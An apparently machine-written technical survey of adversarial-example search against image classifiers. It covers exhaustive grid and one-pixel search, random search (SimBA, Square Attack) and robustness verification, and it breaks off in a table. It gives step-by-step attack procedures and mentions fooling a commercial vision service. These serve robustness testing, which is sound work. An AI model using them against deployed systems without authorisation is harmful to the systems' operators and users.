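# Finding misleading inputs with trained generators and with random, exhaustive and evolutionary search

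## What these attacks look for and what to settle before starting

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. It usually starts as an ordinary input, such as a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly. The attacker then adds a perturbation, a change small enough that a person would still label the photograph the same way. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It dates the modern methods to 2013, when two groups independently used gradient optimisation to produce such inputs for linear models and neural networks.

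Adversarial examples are useful to testers as well as attackers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails one time in a billion from one that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of triggering the failure, while a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

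*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can matter. A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels, and the model's score is a weighted sum of them. If every number moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε = 8/255, m = 0.01 and n = 3,072, the rise is about 0.96, though each number moved by only 3% of its range. If each number instead moves up or down by ε at random, the effects mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.017. The large rise comes from thousands of small changes that all push the score the same way, and attacks differ mainly in how they find such changes.

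### The number to push below zero

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on input $x$, $y$ for the true class, and $S$ for the perturbation set, meaning all the changes the tester allows. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, a paper on a random-search method, put the task in this form:

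$$\min_{\delta \in S}\;\Big[\,f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta)\,\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the margin loss, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The model is right when this is positive and wrong when it is negative, so a search can stop at the first $\delta$ that makes it negative. Suppose a model chooses among three classes and the picture shows a cat.

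| Input | Cat | Dog | Ship | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| With perturbation A | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| With perturbation B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| With perturbation C | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

B lowers the cat score more than A does, but A is closer to causing an error because most of the score that cat lost in A went to one other class. C is an adversarial example. A tester who received only the predicted label would get "cat" for the first three rows and could not tell that A is closer to an error than B.

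The choice of loss affects how well an attack works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried seven objectives in the same gradient attack and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. A margin on the network's raw outputs did best, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one earlier papers had mostly suggested, did worst.

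A negative margin settles the question for that input. A positive margin after a long search does not, since a better attack might still succeed. Carlini and Wagner put this in terms of bounds: attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while a lower bound needs a proof, which is much harder to get. (For a small enough perturbation set, trying every member also settles it.)

### Which changes to allow

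Most image tests limit the size of the perturbation with a norm, a measure of the overall size of a list of numbers. The three common norms permit the following changes to the 32×32 colour image, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

- The ℓ0 norm is the number of altered pixels. A limit of 1 lets a single pixel take any colour at all and freezes the other 1,023.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values move at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
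- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A limit of 0.5 allows a change of 127 steps in one channel of one pixel, or about 2.3 steps in every value, or anything between.

ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits allow quite different changes. Turning one black pixel white has an ℓ2 length of 1.73, and shifting every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so an ℓ2 limit barely distinguishes them. Of the two, an ℓ0 limit of 1 allows only the single-pixel change, while an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the shift to every value.

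The units need checking too. Under ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner count an altered pixel once, but an earlier attack in their comparison counts each colour channel, so a pixel changed in all three channels counts as 3. Some papers give ℓ∞ limits on the 0–255 scale and others on the 0–1 scale. The result also has to be a real image, with whole-number brightness values. Rounding can undo a very fine perturbation, so Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

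Any norm only approximates the condition that matters, which is that the correct answer has not changed. The approximation fails if the limit is too loose. Carlini and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat guessing, and a paper that reports otherwise has used a broken attack. A norm limit can also exclude changes that real attackers make. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. A small ℓ∞ limit would exclude most such edits. For malware or text, the perturbation set needs its own rules, because the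 program must still run and the sentence must keep its meaning.

### Which error, what access, how many queries

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one class chosen in advance, so the tester replaces the loss with the highest other score minus the target class's score. Perturbation C above succeeds as an untargeted attack but clearly fails as a targeted one with "ship" as the target (0.45 − 0.13 = 0.32, which is above zero). An untargeted success can be a weak result when classes are similar. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes many dog breeds, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* because they doubted that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman means much. For someone defending a model, resistance to untargeted attacks is a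 stronger claim than resistance to targeted ones.

Access comes in four levels:

- With full access, which the literature calls white-box, the tester holds the architecture and weights and can compute gradients.
- With score access, each query (one input sent, one answer received) returns the class scores.
- With label-only access, each query returns just the predicted class.
- With no access, the tester builds the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model held in full, and hopes that it also misleads the target.

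A perturbation transfers when it is made with one model and also misleads another. Transfer rates vary widely between models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-step gradient attack on a ResNet-50, a common image network, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The perturbed pictures misled that network 99.6% of the time. They misled VGG-16, an older network of a related type, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time.

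A tester who owns the model should normally use all available information about it, because a model that is robust to a fully informed attacker is also robust to a less informed one, but not vice versa. Restricted access is appropriate for testing what an outsider could do through a public interface, or when the tester is such an outsider.

Another choice is the query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed per input. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that attacks without gradients often took more than 100,000 queries per input. NIST now says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. A success rate means little unless the budget is reported with it. Average query counts also need care, because they are commonly taken over successful attacks only, as in Andriushchenko and colleagues' plots. Such averages leave out the inputs on which a method used its whole budget and failed.

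### Which inputs count

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack makes it err on 400 of those 800. On the 200 images that it already had wrong, the attack changes the predicted class in 150 cases, each time to another wrong class. One experiment then yields several headline figures:

- The success rate, taken over the images that were right to begin with, is 400/800, or 50%.
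- The fooling rate, the share of all images whose predicted class changes, is 550/1,000, or 55%.
- The share of all images that end up wrong is 600/1,000, or 60%, and some papers call this the success rate.
- Robust accuracy, the share of all test images still classified correctly after the attack, is 40%.

Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an attack as successful only if the model classified the original input correctly, while others require only that the prediction change. Wang and colleagues calculate success rates over all adversarial examples, including those made from images the target model already misclassified. In their results, four fairly weak gradient attacks all score between 39.7% and 40.8% on a model trained to resist attack, while their scores on the vision transformer range from 7.5% to 15.4%. The narrow range on the defended model suggests that much of the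 40% is its ordinary error on unmodified images.

The fooling rate is commonly used in work on universal perturbations, which are single fixed perturbations that mislead a model on most inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one from 10,000 training images, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. When added to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it changed the prediction of the network ResNet-152 on 84.0% of them. They defined the fooling rate by comparing the new label with the model's original label, without using the true label, and *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, adopts the same measure. The fooling rate can therefore differ from the error rate, though the two will be close for an accurate model.

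### The gradient yardstick, and where it breaks

With full access the tester can compute the direction that random noise misses. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the input and moves every value by ε according to its sign: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$. That costs one gradient computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size α and after each step brings the result back inside the perturbation set, an operation written $\Pi$:

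$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very close. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. PGD became the usual benchmark, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone. In tests by Wang and colleagues, FGSM misled the ResNet-50 49.2% of the time, against 99.6% for the ten-step version. But FGSM transferred better to VGG-16, misleading it 54.6% of the time against 36.5%.

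Both methods need a useful gradient. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few levels before classification, the gradient is zero almost everywhere because the rounding function is flat there. PGD then never leaves its starting point, even though the misleading inputs still exist. This is called gradient masking, where a model looks robust only because its gradients are useless to an attack. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term and showed that perturbations from a substitute model could get past masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all said to withstand fully informed attackers, and found that seven relied on masking. Some used operations without a usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. They broke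 six of the seven completely and one partly.

They did so with gradients, though, by replacing the broken component with a smooth approximation or averaging over the randomness. Masking is therefore one reason to want methods that use no gradient of the target, but it doesn't prove that only such methods work. With a gradient-free method, the tester doesn't first have to work out what is wrong with the gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend including at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack in any evaluation, and they treat a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack as strong evidence of masking. Gradient-free methods have weaknesses too. They did poorly against randomised models when Carlini and colleagues gave that advice, and a model that thresholds its scores can stall any attack that relies on small score differences. Andriushchenko and colleagues add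 that methods that estimate the gradient from such differences often suffer from masking too.

### Searching each time, or training once

One of the two main ways to attack a target without its gradient is to run a separate search for each input, reusing nothing from earlier ones. The search proposes candidates from the perturbation set, queries the target, and uses the outputs to decide what to try next. Exhaustive enumeration, random search and evolutionary algorithms all work like this, and they need only the target's scores, or in some versions only its labels.

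The alternative is to train a generator, a network that takes an input and outputs a perturbation for it. The tester runs many inputs through the generator, adds each perturbation to its input, measures the effect on a model they have full access to, and adjusts the generator's weights until its perturbations reliably cause errors. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction between optimising a single image and learning a distribution of deceptive ones. Training takes a lot of computation, but each new input then needs only one forward pass, so the method is worthwhile when there are enough inputs to attack.

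Training a generator normally uses gradients, but they can come from a surrogate model. The tester then needs the target only to check the result, and success depends on whether perturbations that fool the surrogate also fool the target. If the tester trains the generator directly against a target that masks its gradients, the masking interferes with training, as it does with other gradient-based attacks. When an input is hard to attack, a search can keep querying the target with new candidates, whereas a plain generator always produces the same perturbation for the same image.

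## Testing every allowed change, or a random sample of them

The most direct search tries every change in the perturbation set. It works when a few numbers describe each change, such as an angle of rotation and two shifts. The tester lists some values for each number, applies every combination to the input, and keeps the one with the lowest margin loss. When the numbers vary continuously, the search covers only a grid of points and could miss an error between two of them. The tester repeats the search on a finer grid to check whether the result changes.

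Grid search uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. It can find errors using labels alone, and its queries can all run in parallel because none depends on the answer to another. However, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of values being changed. A grid with $m$ values for each of $d$ numbers has $m^d$ points. Three numbers with ten values each take 1,000 queries, but two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would take $2^{3072}$ queries, a number with 925 digits.

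### Rotating and shifting images

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran a grid search over rotation angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, which is 24 pixels on ImageNet and 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (28×28 grey images of handwritten digits). Five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles give 775 candidates per image. A person barely notices most of these changes, but they alter so many pixel values that a small norm limit would exclude them.

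The table gives the share of all test images that ordinarily trained models still classified correctly.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 gradient steps on angle and shifts | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| All 775 grid points | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

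Although the gradient attack had full access to the model, it did worse than ten random guesses on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it did about as well as a single random guess. The most misleading case was an ImageNet model trained on randomly rotated and shifted images. It classified 66.0% of unmodified images correctly and 66.1% after the gradient attack, so a tester who relied on gradients would have concluded that rotations and shifts did no harm. The grid search reduced the model's accuracy to 32.9%.

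To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low, and the MNIST plots also had large flat areas. Gradient steps stop at the nearest peak and make no progress on a flat area. This matters less for changes to individual pixels, where Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached similar losses from any starting point. Engstrom and colleagues suspect the difference arises because rotations and shifts have so few dimensions. The angles that fool a model also don't form one continuous range, so a model can misclassify an image at one angle, get it right a few degrees further on, and then get it wrong again.

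The models failed even when rotating and shifting pushed no part of the picture out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested models on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Training against small pixel changes did not help much either. An MNIST model trained this way kept only 1.2% accuracy under grid search, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary model.

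The grid is fairly coarse. Its five evenly spaced shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) compared the 775-point grid with one of 7,500 points (10 × 10 × 75) on three sets of small images. The finer grid lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points and took about ten times the computation. This suggests that the coarser grid misses little on small images, but the comparison covered only models trained to resist rotations and shifts, and no images as large as ImageNet's.

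Halving the spacing is a better way to refine a grid because it keeps every old point, so the measured accuracy cannot rise. Going from 5 to 9 shifts along each of the two axes and from 31 to 61 angles gives 4,941 points. Using ten evenly spaced shifts over the same range instead would leave out the middle three of the original five, so in principle the finer grid could miss an error that the coarser one caught.

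### How much a random sample can tell

The worst-of-10 attack in the table is the simplest form of random sampling. The tester draws $k$ transformations independently, tries them all, and keeps the worst. Suppose that a share $p$ of the allowed transformations fools the model on a given image. One draw misses with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ miss with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

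$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, the chance of finding at least one fooling transformation is 89%. With $p = 0.01$, it is just under 10%. Ten draws will therefore usually catch an image that fails under many transformations but miss one that fails under only a few. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a small number of fooling transformations, but a significant fraction failed on at least 20% of the grid.

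This unevenness makes it risky to extrapolate from an average. The CIFAR-10 model was 60.9% accurate after a single random transformation. If every image had the same chance of being misclassified, the share still classified correctly after all ten draws would be $0.609^{10}$, or 0.7%. The measured share was 20.1%, because the images still classified correctly after the early draws are mostly ones on which the model is hard to fool.

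When $k$ draws find no errors, the same formula gives an upper limit on $p$. Any $p$ for which $(1-p)^k$ is below 0.05 would produce this result less than one time in twenty. Excluding those values gives a 95% confidence limit of about $3/k$, where 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. A thousand draws without an error suggest that fewer than 0.3% of the transformations fool the model on that image. For ten draws, the limit is about a quarter, but the approximation is less accurate for small $k$ and gives 30%.

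No number of draws brings the limit to zero, and an attacker needs only one transformation that works. If exactly one of the 775 grid points fools the model, 775 random draws from the grid have a 63% chance of finding it, because many draws repeat earlier ones. Testing each point once always finds it. Random draws from the continuous range can land between grid points, so it makes sense to add some to a grid search.

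Sampling is also fast enough to use in training, where a full grid would make training take hundreds of times as long. Engstrom and colleagues drew 10 random transformations each time a training image came up and trained on the one with the highest loss. Training took about six times as long. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with the usual remedy of applying one random transformation to each training image.

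| Training | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, grid search | ImageNet, unmodified | ImageNet, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| One random transformation | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, training on one random transformation per image lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and barely improved accuracy under attack. Training on the worst of 10 random transformations raised accuracy under attack by 21 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Drawing more than 10 seems to add little. Yang and colleagues tried 20 draws on CIFAR-10 and gained less than one point, while training took about three times as long.

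They also found that gradient steps on the angle and shifts work well in training but are a poor test of robustness. A CIFAR-10 model trained on such steps was 89.9% accurate against the same kind of attack and 69.7% accurate against the grid, so testing it only with gradient steps would have overstated its robustness by about 20 percentage points.

### Every one-pixel change

Some perturbation sets are already finite, so a complete search can test every allowed change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness values, so there are 784 × 255 = 199,920 ways to change exactly one pixel. In *AESOP*, Nam and Kil (2023) tried all of them on each of the 10,000 MNIST test images for three convolutional networks. The search took about 18 seconds per image on a PC with a graphics card.

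An image counted as attackable if any one-pixel change altered the predicted class. For the most accurate network, 216 of the 10,000 images (2.16%) were attackable, though the network misclassified only 0.22% of the unmodified images. The other two networks had attackable rates of 1.02% and 0.96%, and error rates of 0.27% and 0.33% on unmodified images. For the remaining 9,784 images, the search proves that no one-pixel change alters the most accurate network's prediction. Differential evolution, the evolutionary search behind the best-known one-pixel attack, can't prove this because it tries only some of the possible changes.

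Nam and Kil then looked for ways to shorten the list of changes to test. Of the 3,949 vulnerable pixels they counted, 95% changed the prediction over a run of at least ten consecutive brightness values, so testing only every tenth value should miss few of them. When they did this and also skipped the pixels at the image's outer edge, the search found 214 of the 216 attackable images in 1.7 seconds each.

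Skipping pixels worked less well. About 94.5% of the vulnerable pixels had a vulnerable neighbour in the same row or column, so Nam and Kil inferred that testing every other pixel in both directions, a quarter of the total, would still find 94.5% of the attacks. When they ran that search with every tenth brightness value, it found 167 of the 216 attackable images, or 77.3%. The inference fails partly because two neighbours in the same row can both fall in a row that the search skips. In addition, the 94.5% is a share of pixels, so images with dozens of vulnerable pixels dominate it. The 77.3% is a share of images, so an image with only one vulnerable pixel, which a coarse search easily misses, counts as much as any other. A tester using a coarse lattice should first compare it with the full search on some of the images.

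Colour images allow far more changes than greyscale ones. Each pixel can take 256³, or about 16.8 million, colours, so a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion one-pixel changes. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) test only the eight corners of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are each either fully on or fully off. That leaves 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 candidates, which a graphics card can test quickly.

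Testing only the corners of the colour cube would miss nothing if the model's scores were linear in the pixel's colour, because a linear function on a cube reaches its extremes at the corners. Real networks are not linear, so an intermediate colour might work even if all 8,192 corner changes fail. The long runs of vulnerable values on MNIST suggest that extreme colours catch most one-pixel attacks, but testing the corners cannot rule out an attack among the other 17 billion changes.

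### Two pixels and more

A CIFAR-10 image has 523,776 pairs of pixels, and each pair has 64 combinations of corner colours. Changing two pixels therefore gives 33.5 million candidates per image, and changing three gives 91 billion.

A search for two-pixel attacks would miss some if it checked only pixels that work alone. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepCheck, a tool that searched MNIST images for one-pixel and two-pixel attacks. It found one vulnerable pixel out of 784 in an image of a 2, and 47 in an image of a 7. Its two-pixel search covered only the 5% of pixels it rated most important, about 39, which reduced the number of pairs from 306,936 to 741. It still found several pairs that fooled the network although neither pixel did so alone.

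Croce and Hein's method, CornerSearch, uses the one-pixel results to decide which combinations to try. It works in four steps:

1. Query all 8,192 one-pixel corner changes, and stop if one of them causes an error.
2. For each wrong class, rank the changes by how far they bring that class's score above the original class's. Make one more ranking for whichever wrong class comes closest.
3. Take the top 100 of a ranking and draw $k$ changes at random, favouring those near the top. The change at rank $i$ has probability $(201-2i)/10{,}000$, so the first is 199 times as likely as the last.
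4. Apply the drawn changes together and query the result. Do this 1,000 times for each ranking, first with $k = 2$, then with $k = 3$, and so on up to 50.

The ranking happens only once, so a bad early choice can't leave the search stuck, and the tester can send candidates in large batches. With ten classes, though, the search still needs many queries, about 498,000 for one image if every candidate fails.

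On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch fooled a network on 99.56% of the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in the test set. Half of the successful attacks changed two pixels or fewer, while the gradient attacks in the same comparison needed a median of at least 11. On larger images, with 50,176 pixels each, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, a gradient attack. But CornerSearch succeeded on only 93% of the 89 images, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them and ran about 55 times faster.

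Croce and Hein's comparison on MNIST models shows how much the choice of attack can affect measured robust accuracy. They let each attack change up to 15 pixels in each of 500 test images. One of the attacks, PGD₀, is their version of projected gradient descent for this setting. It keeps only the most useful pixel changes after each step.

| Model trained | SparseFool (gradient) | PGD₀ (gradient) | CornerSearch |
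|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ2 changes | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| Against few-pixel changes | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

The model trained against ℓ∞ changes looks almost perfectly robust under one attack and has no robustness under another. PGD₀ beat CornerSearch on two of the four models, so it is sensible to run both and count an image as robust only if neither attack succeeds on it.

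OPPSLA, a tool from 2023, reduces the number of queries by learning a good order in which to try pixels and colours. The tester gives it a classifier and some training images, and it writes a short program whose conditions, based on the image's pixels and the classifier's outputs, determine what to try next. To find good conditions, it makes random changes to the program, favouring those that reduce the number of queries. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its programs often needed a tenth of the queries of earlier attacks, and a program learned on one classifier also worked on others. OPPSLA can be extended to attacks on several pixels. But a better order saves no queries when there is no misleading change to find, because the tester still has to make all 8,192 queries to rule out all 8,192 corner changes.

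*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) chooses changes one pixel at a time instead of searching over combinations of pixels. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it moves each of a pixel's three colour values up or down by ε, which gives eight options. It queries all eight, keeps the best if it lowers the margin loss, and moves on to the next pixel with the earlier changes still in place. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, whereas trying every combination would take $2^{3072}$. The method uses a surrogate model's gradients to put the pixels likely to matter most first.

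Testing only the two extremes is also an approximation. In 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, 70% of the changes were at plus or minus ε, and the rest lay in between. Settling one pixel at a time is another approximation, because it may miss two changes that work only together. After one full pass, a single-pixel change may still lower the loss, because a change to a later pixel can alter the best choice for an earlier one. Wang, Chang and colleagues write that no such change can lower it further, but this is true only after a full pass in which nothing changes.

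In tests with 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and at most 20,000 queries per image, GreedyPixel succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, with an average of 1,997 queries. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it succeeded on 60%. The main obstacle is image size. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so one pass takes 401,408 queries, and 20,000 queries cover only 5% of the pixels. Without the ℓ∞ limit, each pixel could take any of the eight extreme colours, and the success rate on ImageNet rose to 99.9%, with an average of 980 queries. A failure under the tight limit may therefore be due more to the cap on queries than to the model.

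### Proving a whole set safe without listing it

A tester with full access to the model can sometimes rule out every change in a large set with a short calculation. Suppose the margin on an image is 0.30 and the score is a weighted sum of pixel values. For each pixel, the tester calculates the most that changing it could lower the margin. If the three largest amounts are 0.09, 0.08 and 0.06, then changing any three pixels can lower the margin by at most 0.23, which is too little to change the prediction. On an MNIST image, this takes 784 small calculations and a sort, and covers all 80 million sets of three pixels at every possible brightness.

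For a real network, a program called a verifier replaces each nonlinear step with straight lines that lie above and below it, then does a similar calculation to get a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the model is robust on the whole set. If it is negative, the model may still be robust, because the straight lines allow outputs that the network can't produce. The bounds get looser as the set grows, so a verifier usually has to split a large set into parts.

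The parts can overlap in useful ways. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, build on the fact that if no change to a particular block of, say, 30 pixels can fool the model, then no change to any five of those 30 can either. The verifier needs enough blocks for every set of five pixels to lie inside at least one of them. With seven pixels and sets of two, these seven blocks of three are enough to cover all 21 pairs:

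{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}

When a block fails, the verifier splits it into smaller blocks. Once a block has shrunk to the number of pixels an attacker may change, an exact but slow solver checks it. Working in blocks saves essential time, since an MNIST image has 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. An earlier verifier, Calzone, often failed to finish a five-pixel check within five hours. Shapira and colleagues chose better blocks, which cut the average time for five-pixel proofs by a factor of 5.1 and let them prove some images safe against six-pixel changes within 42 minutes.

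*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem by assuming that one particular pixel is among the five changed ones, then bounding the effect of the other four, wherever they are. On an MNIST image, 784 such checks cover every set of five. Where a check fails, the verifier assumes a second pixel has changed too and tries again. It can also handle groups of pixels together. At five pixels it proved 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional ones, in 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier proved 42.5% and 61.4%. The tests used 13 networks and small images, only ten of them from CIFAR-10, so they don't show how well the method would work on anything the size of an ImageNet model.

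The same approach works for word substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted synonyms, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible sentences. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the sentence, a verifier can find the lowest and highest value of each number across the permitted words, then bound the model's output over all these ranges at once. The ranges also include many lists that match no word, so the check may fail even when no permitted substitution would fool the model.

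## Random search: keep a random change if it helps

In random sampling every draw is independent, so a promising draw does nothing to improve the next one. Random search builds on the best candidate found so far. The tester makes a random change $u$ to the current perturbation $\delta_i$, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss $L$ falls:

$$\delta_{i+1}=\begin{cases}\delta_i+u & \text{if } L(x+\delta_i+u)<L(x+\delta_i)\\ \delta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

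The linear model from the start of the report shows how much this helps. It has 3,072 inputs, and moving every value by 8/255 in the right direction raises the score by 0.96. The best of 3,072 independent random sets of directions would raise it by about 0.06. Suppose the tester instead starts from one random set and uses each query to reverse the direction of one randomly chosen value, keeping the reversal if it helps. After 3,072 queries, the score would be up by about 0.61.

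Random search only compares losses, so it needs no gradient. It also works with awkward perturbation sets, such as "any 50 pixels" or "one patch anywhere in the image", as long as the tester can generate allowed candidates. The number of queries depends mainly on the proposal distribution, which is the rule for drawing the random changes.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, described a very short version called SimBA. It uses a list of directions that all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In the simplest list, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. SimBA picks an unused direction at random, adds a step of size ε along it, and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. Otherwise, it subtracts the step instead, and if that doesn't help either, it drops the direction.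 Each direction takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation after $T$ accepted steps is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$. For example, 400 steps of 0.2 give a length of at most 4. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same length.

Guo and colleagues' other list contains wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. They started with the broadest eighth of these waves and added finer ones if those ran out. On a ResNet-50, a step one way or the other lowered the true-class probability for 98% of the wave directions, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions.

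On 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, the pixel version succeeded on 98.6% with an average of 1,665 queries, and the wave version on 97.8% with an average of 1,283. A few hard images raised these averages, and the medians were lower, at 944 and 582. In targeted attacks, the wave version again had the lower median but failed on a few percent of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, and tried to remove each image's top three labels. They succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per image at the time.

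SimBA cannot undo a poor step, because every later step is at right angles to it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stops rising once the perturbation reaches the length limit. With steps of 0.2 and an ℓ2 limit of 5, the perturbation reaches the limit after 625 accepted steps, however many queries remain. SimBA is still used as a baseline, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as a strong one.

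### Square Attack, step by step

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, changes a whole square of pixels at a time and can overwrite its earlier changes. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move red, green and blue up or down by ε, choosing each direction at random.
2. Look up the current width of the square in a fixed schedule, and place a square of that width at a random position.
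3. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value of that channel inside the square.
4. Clip the result so that no value is more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the model. Keep the new image if the margin loss fell, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
6. Stop when the margin loss drops below zero or the queries run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

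The step of 2ε lets any value switch from one extreme to the other. For example, if ε = 0.05 and a red value was originally 0.60, its limits are 0.55 and 0.65. If the stripes raised it to 0.65, a change of −0.10 takes it to 0.55. If it was already at 0.55, the same change takes it to 0.45 and clipping returns it to 0.55. After clipping, each channel is shifted from its original values in the same direction across the whole square, so the change has one of eight possible colours. The attack keeps the square if the margin loss falls, say from 0.30 to 0.27, and discards it if the loss rises to 0.31.

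The only setting is $p$, the share of the image's pixels that the first squares cover. On a 224×224 image with $p = 0.05$, that is 0.05 × 50,176, or about 2,509 pixels, so the squares are 50 pixels wide. The first halving of $p$ leaves about 1,254 pixels and a width of 35. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the whole schedule is:

| After query | Start | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
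|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width in pixels | 50 | 35 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

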